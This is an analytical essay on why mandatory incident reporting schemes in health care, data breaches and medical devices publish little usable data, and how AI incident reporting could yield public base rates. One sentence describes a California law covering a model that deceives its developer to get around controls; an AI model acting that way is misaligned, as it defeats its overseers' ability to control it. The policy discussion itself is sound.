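# Why mandatory incident reporting schemes often publish little, and how AI incident reporting could produce public base rates

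## How an incident report becomes, or fails to become, public knowledge

A mandatory incident reporting scheme legally requires organisations to tell an authority when certain things go wrong. Hospitals report serious injuries to patients, airlines report collisions, laboratories report staff exposures to dangerous germs, and many companies must report stolen customer data. Since 2023, China, the European Union, California and New York have also adopted reporting duties for AI systems. Some authorities publish a record of each case, some publish a yearly total, and some publish nothing, so the public can't always find out how often a particular failure happens.

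An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or a failure that a law defines as reportable. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), however, counts near misses as incidents. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves them out, according to the comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). California's law on the most capable models covers certain deaths, injuries and catastrophic harms. It also covers cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. Including near misses can greatly increase the totals. One health care estimate, which Wei and Heim cite, puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful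 events.

### Mandatory schemes, voluntary schemes and news databases

The usual distinction between mandatory and voluntary reporting comes from a medical report, the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000). Mandatory schemes mainly hold organisations to account for deaths and serious injuries, and the body that runs them can usually investigate and fine. Voluntary schemes collect reports of near misses and minor harm, in confidence and without penalties, mainly to learn from them. The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which US pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems. The aviation regulator chose NASA to run it. NASA has no power to punish the people who report, and it has received more than two million reports since 1975.

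Officials do not always receive the records that the law requires organizations to keep. The US workplace safety agency requires employers to keep injury records in a standard format and show them to inspectors, but employers did not routinely submit those records when the Institute of Medicine described the system.

Some public databases collect incidents that journalists have already covered. They include the AI Incident Database, which is supported by volunteers, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls citizen reporting. Nobody is required to report to these databases. Their contents are public from the start, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they lack activity logs, system details and information about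 the tools an AI agent used. They also miss incidents that never made the news, and nobody knows how many there are. Still, official schemes cannot easily replace them as an independent check on what companies report, a use that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes.

### One incident, five steps

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions. The agent doubles a patient's dose of a blood thinner, and the patient is hospitalised with internal bleeding. Suppose also that the law gives the chain 15 days to report serious harm of this kind to a health regulator. Five things have to happen before the case can count towards a public rate.

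Somebody has to notice the incident. The hospital doctors see a bleed, which is a known risk of the drug at any dose, and may never ask who set the dose. The pharmacy may file the family's call as a customer complaint. Real hospitals miss many cases this way. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked hospitals' own records for harm events that an earlier study had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Half were missing. Staff often had not regarded the event as harm, or said that recording such events was not standard practice. Software monitoring does not solve this by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

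Then the organisation has to report it. The chain's lawyers might conclude that the AI was not the cause, because a pharmacist should have caught the error, and that the law therefore does not apply. They might also fear a lawsuit. HHS OIG's companion study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them, but they reported only five.

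The reporting fraction is the share of reportable incidents that are both noticed and reported. If hospitals notice half of their reportable events and report a third of those, the fraction is about one in six. This figure is rough, because 15 events is a small sample and staff may notice the gravest cases more readily than the rest. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) cites studies with similar results, in which reporting systems picked up 7–15% of adverse events. The fraction can be much higher in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems, and these collisions are presumably hard to overlook.

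Next, the regulator has to receive the report and check it. It has to establish whether the AI agent set the dose and whether the hospital has already reported the same bleed. It also has to decide whether a faulty software update that doubles the dose for forty patients is one incident or forty, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of AI incident reporting. Checking can change the count a good deal. Canada's public health agency received 185 reports from licensed laboratories in 2024, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 102 described contact between staff and a pathogen or toxin. The agency ruled out 31 of the 102 and confirmed 71.

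Checking reports also takes staff, which many authorities lack. When the Institute of Medicine interviewed officials in 13 states, New York State's hospital scheme was receiving about 20,000 reports a year. Many of the officials said they lacked the money or staff for more than limited analysis, and several described the reports they received as inadequate and inconsistent. Few states combined reports to look for trends. A report can therefore stay on file indefinitely without anyone deciding to keep it secret.

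The regulator then has to release something. A law may forbid it, officials may decide against it, or nobody may have planned for publication. In the states the Institute of Medicine studied, filing a report did not in itself lead to public release.

Last, somebody has to combine the released figure with exposure, the amount of use over which incidents are counted. For the pharmacy agent, exposure would be the number of prescriptions it processed, which the chain knows but may have no duty to disclose. Similarly, laboratories in the Canadian scheme need not describe their workforce when they report, so *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* warns readers against treating the mix of affected staff as a measure of who is most at risk. Technicians could make up most of the cases because they are in more danger or because there are more of them.

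### Four levels of publication

Release is not all or nothing. The table shows what an outsider would learn about the pharmacy case at each of four levels.

| Level | What the public sees | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No trace of the case | Nothing |
| Aggregate data | "Serious dosing incidents involving AI this year: 30" | Follow the total, but not recheck it or sort it differently |
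| De-identified records | An entry for a doubled dose of a blood thinner by an automated agent, with a hospital stay and no names | Count, regroup and look for patterns across cases |
| Named records | The same entry with the pharmacy chain and the AI product | Compare companies and products |

Aggregate data are totals or summaries that don't show individual incidents. De-identified and named records are both record-level data, with one entry for each incident. Named records identify the organisation or the product. None of the states in the Institute of Medicine's interviews ever released a patient's identity.

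Actual schemes do not always fit one row. Florida could not release anything that identified a hospital or patient, and published only a statewide summary. Some other states named facilities online, but only after taking official action against them. New York was planning to publish the number of reports from each hospital but nothing about individual reports, so its data would be aggregated but would still name hospitals.

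Mandatory reports can still be de-identified, meaning stripped of details that would reveal who reported or who was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the EU's rules on aviation occurrences combine mandatory reporting with de-identification. But de-identification makes reports less detailed. For AI incidents, the paper suggests replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains a fair number of reports. A reader would then learn that dosing errors occur, but perhaps not that they follow a particular kind of software update.

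Telling the victims, telling the regulator and telling the public are three separate duties, and an organisation can meet one while neglecting the others. The pharmacy chain might phone the patient's family and file its report on time while the public learns nothing. Or a newspaper might break the story before the regulator hears about it. WHO lists openness towards patients and public reporting as different uses of incident information. Wei and Heim found that writers on AI governance often use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake a law that requires reports for one that requires publication.

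### Why a count is not a rate

A base rate is how often a kind of incident happens per unit of use, such as per million tasks or per thousand implants. Suppose the regulator publishes a total of 30 reports about prescription agents. The reported rate is 30 per million if the agents processed one million prescriptions, but 0.03 per million if they processed one billion.

The reporting fraction moves the answer again. If only one incident in ten reaches the regulator, the 30 reports stand for about 300 incidents, and the base rate is ten times what the reports suggest. Leaving aside false and duplicate reports, the relation is

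reports = base rate × exposure × reporting fraction

To work out a base rate from the number of reports, a reader also needs to know the exposure and the share of incidents that were reported. Knowing the exposure alone is not enough. *Characteristics of Inpatient Falls not Reported in an Incident Reporting System* cites a comparison of acute hospitals whose reported rates ranged from 0.2 to 11.5 falls per 1,000 bed days. The spread came mainly from differences in how readily staff reported falls, so a hospital with a low rate was not necessarily safe. Changes over time can mislead in the same way. Colorado's hospital scheme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, but the state's hospitals are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous.

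The Canadian laboratory scheme shows that a mandatory scheme can complete all five steps. It published a rate of 67.5 confirmed cases per 1,000 active licences for 2024, based on 71 cases and 1,052 licences. The average for 2016 to 2023 was 55.5, and Tran and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Licences are a crude unit, since one may cover a small laboratory or a very busy one, and the rate omits any case that a laboratory missed or did not report. Even so, outsiders can follow the rate from year to year and see how it was calculated.

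Several groups need numbers like this. Insurers use incident information to price policies. Regulators have to judge whether a rule is worth its burden, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls incident reporting a critical first step towards weighing those costs and benefits with data. Buyers want to compare suppliers. In health care, the National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) describes how purchasers could tie payments to safety figures and patients could use them to choose a hospital. Researchers need rates from before and after a safeguard is introduced to tell whether it worked. A raw count would mislead all of them, most of all when use of a product is growing quickly, because reports then rise even if the product is getting safer.

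### What a scheme is for

It would be unfair to judge every scheme by whether it produces a public incident rate, because reporting systems can serve several purposes. WHO names five: public accountability, a response to the patients and families involved, alerts, a gauge of risk, and learning. It adds that some of these conflict, since staff who expect blame report less.

A scheme built for emergency response needs reports quickly so that officials can warn others and send help, and it may do that well without publishing anything. Likewise, an enforcement scheme has served its purpose once the regulator investigates the pharmacy chain, orders a fix and fines it, even if no one ever adds the report to a total. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the state schemes responded to particular events but were less successful at identifying wider patterns or warning other hospitals.

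Counting reports may also be the wrong way to use them. In a comparison reproduced by WHO, the safety researcher Carl Macrae argues that other industries use reports to find serious or surprising weaknesses and then investigate, while health care tends to collect large numbers of reports and chart the totals as though they measured performance. On that view, rates should come from another source, and a dedicated study can sometimes provide them. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* used one to estimate that about a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2018, compared with 27% ten years earlier.

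Studies of that kind depend on access to patients' files or equally complete records. Where outsiders lack such access and the reports are the only systematic evidence of how often a failure happens, outsiders can only guess at the rate if the authority publishes nothing. For those schemes, it is worth finding out which step fails and whether the authority could fix it without discouraging people from filing reports.

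## Data breach notification laws

A data breach notification law requires an organisation that loses control of people's personal data to warn those people. California has had such a law since 2003, and every US state, the District of Columbia and three territories have one, according to *Data Breaches*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). According to *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017), these laws aim to help victims protect themselves, for instance by changing a password, and to make companies invest more in security out of fear for their reputation.

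### Who has to be told

US state laws require companies to notify residents affected by a breach, with deadlines that vary by state. *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse that counts the District of Columbia as a state, found that 20 states set a limit of 30 to 60 days. The other 31 use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". In 36 states the company must also report to the state attorney general or another agency. This duty often covers only larger breaches. It starts at 500 affected residents in California and above 1,000 in Arizona, according to the *US State Data Breach Notification Chart*.

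Some victims are never told about a breach. Bisogni and colleagues counted 39 states whose laws let a company stay silent if it concludes that harm to customers is unlikely. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 42 states also exempt financial institutions that comply with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Those institutions notify federal bank regulators, who don't publish the notices.

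Hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations fall under the federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA. These rules treat any unauthorised use or disclosure of patient data as a breach unless the organisation can show that the data were probably not compromised. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, from the part of the US health department that enforces the rules, sets out who must hear about it:

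- affected patients, within 60 days of discovery
- prominent local media, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state
- the health department, at the same time as the patients if the breach affects 500 or more people, and otherwise in a yearly batch

In Europe, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach. The duty covers any breach that creates a risk to people's rights and freedoms, according to the French authority, the CNIL. Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the affected people too, but only if the risk to them is high. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) examines the reasons for this two-part design. One result is that European regulators hear about some breaches that the victims never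 learn of. The reverse can happen in many US states, where victims may get letters about a breach that was not reported to any state agency.

### What the public can see

Thirty-six US states require a breach report to an agency, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted only 21 with a public, searchable portal at the start of 2026. Bisogni and colleagues had earlier found 22 states that required notice to the attorney general and seven that published both the breach details and the notification letters. The seven exclude states that posted only a list, so comparing the two counts slightly overstates the growth in publication.

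The U.S. Code requires the health secretary to post the federal health list, which identifies each organisation that had a large breach. According to its 2026 notice *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, the department limits the details to what it would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act, the US public-records law. It publishes yearly totals for smaller breaches.

The UK kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes a dataset with one line for each report but no names. The ICO's *Glossary of terms* explains the fields. The dataset gives dates only by quarter. It also gives some figures as ranges, partly to make specific incidents harder to identify, according to the ICO's *Latest updates* (2024).

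| Output | Named? | What is public | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health department, breaches of 500 or more people | Yes | State, type of organisation, people affected, date submitted, type of breach, where the data were held | 663 breaches from 2024 |
| US health department, smaller breaches | No | Yearly totals, with the most common type of breach and location of data | 74,299 breaches from 2024 |
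| US state portals | Yes | A summary line, the letter to victims, or both | 5,429 filings in the first half of 2026, including federal health filings |
| UK dataset | No | Sector, quarter, type of incident, type of data and people, number affected, hours taken to report, regulator's decision | About 3,600 reports in the last quarter of 2025 |
| US bank regulators | No | Nothing | None |

The UK count comes from ThreatCluster's *Rising Data Breach Trends Highlight Cybersecurity Challenges*, an automated summary, and is less certain than the others.

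People have tried to get more data from the ICO under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. When someone asked in 2025 which organisations were behind the entries in its data, the ICO said it could not release any names it was able to match, because the act exempts information that another law forbids it to disclose. In *IC-494923-K3T6* (2026), the ICO withheld even the number of breaches that police forces reported in 2024. Researchers can sort the UK data by sector, but without names they can't check whether the same organisation has repeated breaches.

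The CNIL also publishes its breach notifications as a dataset that anyone may download and reuse. According to DPO Consulting's *Personal Data Breaches* (2026), the cybersecurity group Forum INCYBER used it to count 8,613 notifications from September 2024 to September 2025, up 45% from the year before.

### Why the public records still give no rate

The thresholds remove most incidents from the named lists. In the health scheme, fewer than one in 100 of the breaches reported for 2024 reached the 500-person mark. Those breaches accounted for 99.9% of the people affected, so the list is a good record of how many people had their data exposed but a poor one of how often organisations fail. It also gives a skewed picture of the causes, which might lead readers to focus too heavily on network security. Hacking made up 81% of the large breaches, while the most common type of small breach was unauthorised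 access or disclosure, and the data in small breaches was most often on paper.

Many entries in the state portals give no cause. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) combined filings from state agencies and the health department. It could not determine the cause of 34% of breaches in the first half of 2026, up from 23% in 2022. This is partly because more of the published filings are summary tables without the letter to victims. But the letters have also become less informative, and the share of breaches with a public letter but no identifiable cause has more than doubled. The group's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found that only 17% of the available letters for 2025 mentioned a specific attack method.

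The number of people affected is often a guess, because companies report before they know it. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, suspects that many entries of exactly 500 or 501 people on the health list are placeholders. The department revises its list. An early version, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Cases Currently Under Investigation*, showed 100 million people for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, and the final figure was 192.7 million. The ICO does not update its dataset after an organisation's first report, and it advises organisations that are unsure to give the highest number of people who might be affected.

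Breach filings can leave the number of people affected very uncertain, as happened after the April 2026 attack on Canvas, a learning platform used by schools and universities. Its owner, Instructure, says Canvas has more than 30 million users at over 8,000 institutions. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found only 15 public filings about the breach, from four states. It accepted the counts in two of them as confirmed, and these added up to about 18,400 people. A Wisconsin listing gave 275 million, an unverified figure that came from the attackers. Including that figure raises the group's total for the half-year from roughly 68 million people to 343 million.

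The breaches themselves are also hard to count. One attack on a supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file separately, each in several states. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse combines filings that seem to describe the same event, which reduced 5,429 filings to 1,969 breaches. Its count of filings also depends on which portals it reads. Its January 2026 report, using 15 sources, counted 8,019 filings for all of 2025. After rebuilding its database and adding six states, it counted 6,480 for the first half of 2025 alone.

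None of these outputs includes a measure of exposure, such as the number of organisations that hold personal data or the number of records they hold. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded about 10% fewer breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which could reflect better security, less reporting or late filings.

Bisogni and colleagues partly made up for the missing exposure data by using US census counts of firms in each state and sector. For a state with none of the legal provisions they studied, their results imply about five publicly reported breaches a year per 100,000 firms in retail and other business. The rate was about four times as high in finance, nine times as high in health care and twelve times as high in education. Retailers are not necessarily safer. Hacking made up an unusually large share of their breaches and accidental disclosure an unusually small one,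 so Bisogni and colleagues suspected that retailers fail to notice or report many of their accidents. The census figures exclude government bodies, so for those they used the number of medical centres as a stand-in.

### Estimating the breaches that stayed hidden

The main purpose of that study was to estimate how many breaches companies had reported to someone without the public finding out, and how many they had detected but told no one about. Its starting point was that in 2014, four states whose attorneys general posted notification letters accounted for about 40% of the breaches in a national database, although they had only 14% of US firms. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit, compiles the database from government sites and the media.

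The study compared the number of breaches in each state and sector with the number of firms there, using 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015. It assumed that a firm in a given sector was equally likely to suffer a breach in any state. Differences between states would then reflect their laws, apart from factors such as crime and income, which it tested separately and which made little difference. The study used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance would predict.

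The table shows the paper's estimates for four features of state law. The last column converts results from the appendix into percentages. Those results exclude finance and general business, the sectors with the most companies that operate in several states.

| Feature of the state law | Effect on publicly known breaches | 95% interval | Without finance and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives and publishes notices | +43% | +7% to +93% | +28%, not significant |
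| Attorney general receives notices but does not publish | +5% | −14% to +28% | −12%, not significant |
| Companies must tell credit reporting agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% | +24%, significant |
| Companies may stay silent if harm is unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% | +2%, not significant |

The second row matters most for explaining why mandatory schemes publish so little. Requiring a report to an official had no detectable effect on what the public learned unless the official published it. The sizes of the known breaches fit this explanation. Where attorneys general published notices, the typical known breach was relatively small. Where they received notices but did not publish them, and credit agencies were not notified, the median known breach involved 6,000 records. The public presumably learned of those breaches mainly because, with so many victims receiving letters, at least one told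 a journalist.

The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have been publicly known in 2015, instead of the actual 781, if every state had published its notices, involved the credit agencies and removed the exemption for harmless breaches. If that is right, the public saw at most 62% of the breaches that companies had detected. The true share would be lower, since the estimate leaves out breaches that companies concealed illegally. The estimate also doesn't cover breaches that companies never noticed.

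One weakness of the estimate is that the database lists a breach under the state where the company has its headquarters, but the duty to notify depends on where the victims live. A company based in a state with a weak law may therefore have followed California's rules. For this reason, the authors repeated the analysis without the two sectors. They describe the results as robust because the effects kept the same direction, but the effect of the exemption did not, going from a clear reduction to roughly zero. The effect of publication shrank and lost statistical significance, though this may be partly because the smaller dataset had 286 observations instead of 478. The finding on publication is still plausible because the database collects breaches directly from attorneys general's websites, but the claim that the exemption hides a fifth of breaches is much weaker.

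The choice of database matters as well. The Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783 breaches for 2014, while Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330.

### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

Notifying people of a breach can help them even if no one compiles the notices into statistics. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the study could compare identity theft in states that had a law with identity theft in states that did not yet have one. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

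The paper puts the share of known identity thefts that came from corporate breaches at up to 35%, so the laws would have prevented at most about 2% of all identity theft. *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reported at the time that an early version of the study from 2008 had also found an overall reduction of about 2%. The outcome measure counts only thefts that victims notice and complain about. A breach letter might prompt more victims to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

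Later researchers have questioned whether an average effect means much. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that scholars have treated the laws as if they were all alike, although the laws differ in who must be told, who can sue and how likely harm must be before notification is required. Kesari's study uses identity theft reports since 2000 and synthetic control, which compares each state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it beforehand. In 2024, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* still called the question of the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". It cites Telang, who co-wrote the 2011 study, for the view that there is little evidence either way.

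### Why some warnings became public records

Publishing breach notices was a fairly small step for US states. The company has already written to the victims, any of whom can show the letter to a reporter, so an attorney general who posts a copy reveals little that was secret. Bisogni and colleagues point out that attorneys general who already receive the notices could easily start publishing them, whereas adding new recipients requires a change in the law. Even so, Washington and Oregon began posting letters only after revising their laws.

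Congress requires the health department to publish large breaches, which is probably why a complete named list exists. The requirement does not guarantee prompt publication, however. The department added no breaches to the list during the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, according to HIPAA Journal (2026).

In Europe, the GDPR sets a lower threshold for telling the regulator about a breach than for telling victims, so a public list of company names would reveal some breaches that the people affected had not heard about. That would be a new penalty for those companies, which had not already sent victims a letter. The UK dataset shows that a regulator can still release individual records under these rules if it leaves out the names.

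Bisogni and colleagues worried that private reporting would produce too many notices. Under a national law that preceded the GDPR, the Dutch regulator received 2,300 in the first three months of 2017, more than the researchers' highest estimate for the entire United States in a year. They expected companies to report almost anything to European regulators as a precaution, since a confidential notice does little damage to a company's reputation, and suggested publishing the notices after a grace period. The US health figures suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. Small breaches are far more common than large ones, so any scheme that collects them will receive many more reports, whether or not it publishes names.

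## Medical device adverse-event databases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device. It has published such reports since 1999 in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. A MAUDE entry usually includes a written account of what happened, whereas most entries in the breach lists are a single line. Anyone can look up what reportedly went wrong with a particular model of infusion pump, but the database can't show how often that pump fails. For about twenty years, the FDA also left millions of reports out of it.

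### Who reports, and what the public sees

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* sets out who has to report what.

| Who | Must tell the FDA about | Must tell the manufacturer about |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | – |
| Importers | Deaths, serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths | Deaths, serious injuries |
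| Doctors, nurses, patients | Nothing, but they may report | Nothing |

Manufacturers must report a malfunction even if it hurt nobody, as long as it could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, or five working days for certain high-risk events. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

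Before publishing a report in its MAUDE database, the FDA removes trade secrets, private medical details, and the identities of the patient, the hospital and whoever first reported the event. The published entry still includes the manufacturer, brand and model, and usually the patient's age and sex. Under FDA regulations, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the event, which gives companies some protection when their reports become public.

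The FDA adds new reports to MAUDE every month. The database's search page covers the last ten years. The downloadable files go back to the early 1990s and held more than 23 million reports by the end of 2025.

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. It scheduled MAUDE's move for the end of May, promised to publish reports in real time, and expected fewer public-records requests as a result. The announcement compared real-time publication with quarterly publication, but MAUDE was already updated monthly, so devices gain less than some other products. AEMS does not address the main limits of the data, and the FDA warns its users, as it warned MAUDE users, that reports cannot be used to determine how often an event occurs.

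### The reports that stayed out of MAUDE

FDA regulations allow a manufacturer to ask for an exemption from the normal reporting rules. From 1997 the agency used this power to run a programme called alternative summary reporting. A company with an exemption could send the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing individual reports about certain well-known problems with a device. The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE. Companies still had to report deaths individually, with a narrow exception for some heart valves.

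In 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the programme's internal database since 2016. The FDA said that about 100 devices had received exemptions, but declined to give a full list. The exempted devices included mechanical ventilators, pacemaker electrodes and implantable defibrillators.

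The programme began as a way to cut paperwork. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed it, told KFF Health News that scandals over under-reporting had led to criminal penalties for device companies. About 15 staff then had to review the thousands of reports that arrived each month, many so similar that reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, reviewers could quickly look for new problems or sudden increases in old ones. Kessler recalled that the list of exempt devices was public at the start, when there were only a few, and said he did not know why that had changed.

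In 2016, the exemption kept nearly 10,000 reports of surgical stapler malfunctions out of the public record. Companies sent those reports to the internal database and publicly filed only 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions. Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue during operations, and if one fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw one lock up while removing an appendix, searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. Kwazneski then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

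KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* describes figures the FDA later released for a longer period. From 2011 through 2018, the agency received nearly 110,000 reports of malfunctions or injuries, and more than 56,000 of them were not public. The public share is much larger than the 84 reports from 2016 would suggest, probably because the longer count also includes reports filed under "staples", which experts told the news service was just another name for the same problem. A surgeon who searched MAUDE only for staplers would have missed those reports too.

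The exemption also made it hard to compare companies. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used exemptions until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other major maker, said it never had. Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015, when it was still using exemptions, to 11,000 in 2018. Someone who looked only at MAUDE might have concluded that the staples had suddenly become dangerous. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said sales representatives could benefit from the exemptions by showing doctors only the public reports for a device.

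### The FDA's reasons and the critics' case

The FDA said the programme covered only well-documented events that the agency already knew about, and that summaries made its reviews more efficient without lowering their quality. It also said the public didn't see the summaries because the spreadsheets' format didn't work with MAUDE. From 2017 it required companies to file a companion report in MAUDE giving the total number of events in each spreadsheet, so the public could see the totals but not the individual cases.

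Critics objected that the FDA might know about a problem while the people using the device did not. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had never heard of the programme. Nor had the device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on equipment hazards. S. Lori Brown, a former FDA official who had used the data in research, said that doctors who relied on the public reports could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a device. Some critics also doubted that the agency had made good use of what it knew. It had kept staplers in its lowest-risk category, which also included tongue depressors, while reports of malfunctions accumulated.

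Efficiency is a good reason to accept spreadsheets, but not to keep them secret. The format argument is weaker, because the FDA eventually published the spreadsheets as separate files outside MAUDE and could presumably have done so years earlier.

Staplers lost their exemption in February 2019. That June, the FDA formally ended the programme, revoked the remaining exemptions and released 5.7 million old reports. The files now contain more than six million records, including follow-ups to earlier reports, and cover 1999 to April 2019. They are still separate from MAUDE, the main database, so a MAUDE search misses them. Adding the two sources together risks counting events twice, because the companion reports cover some of the same cases. In 2021 the FDA moved staplers to a higher-risk category and issued new advice on using them safely.

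### Summary reports since 2019

Alternative summary reporting was one of several exemptions. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that holds up organs, could file one public injury report and attach a spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. One such report covered 1,175 patients. In 2017, eight mesh makers sent the FDA nearly 12,000 injury reports this way. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot filed a single report covering about 1,400 alleged injuries, some dating back to 2004.

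In 2018 the FDA also finalised a programme that lets companies summarise malfunctions for up to 5,600 types of device. Unlike the old spreadsheets, these summaries go into the public database. *Industry, Experts Debate Consequences of FDA's Proposed Device Summary Malfunction Reports* (Mezher, 2018) reports that industry welcomed the savings, while some doctors worried that the proposal gave companies too much discretion.

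MAUDE now has a field for the number of events each report summarises. To count incidents correctly, researchers have to add up that field instead of counting reports, which works only if companies fill it in properly. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, a BMJ study from November 2026 found that 11% of summary reports wrongly said they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study also found that 57% of the summaries used a code meaning nobody had identified a problem with the device or its use. Summary reporting had grown, partly through exemptions the FDA never announced. An undercount of 12,000 is small next to two million reports a year, but it could badly distort the figures for an individual product.

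### Late reports

Some reports reach MAUDE long after the event. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 first reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the study compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

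| Time taken to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said that companies had missed the deadline for over 1.2 million reports. That number includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have arrived on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with valid dates, were definitely late. These included 1,004 death reports, about 7% of all death reports in the study. Lateness was more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%).

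Three companies filed more than half of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Becton Dickinson said its reports came from a retrospective review of two million service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from delayed customer complaints. If so, some reports were late because the company was looking harder for old incidents, which regulators would presumably want to encourage. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why companies reported late, but noted that the rules don't allow it whatever the reason.

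Late reports often arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of late reports, and its manufacturer filed all of those in the month it recalled the device. A chart of reports by date received would show a spike in failures that month, although the failures had happened earlier. Researchers can partly correct for this by using the date of the event, if the company supplied a valid one. But recent months will always look safer than they were, because some of their reports have yet to arrive.

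The study suggested that the FDA or an outside group could regularly publish a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. The FDA already publishes the dates needed to compile one. The study couldn't measure incidents that companies never reported.

### Why MAUDE gives no rate

The FDA advises against using MAUDE, its database of medical device reports, to estimate how often events happen, follow rates over time or compare devices. MAUDE's files contain about 863,000 device records for 2015 and 2.9 million for 2025. That rise could come from heavier device use, fuller reporting or more dangerous devices.

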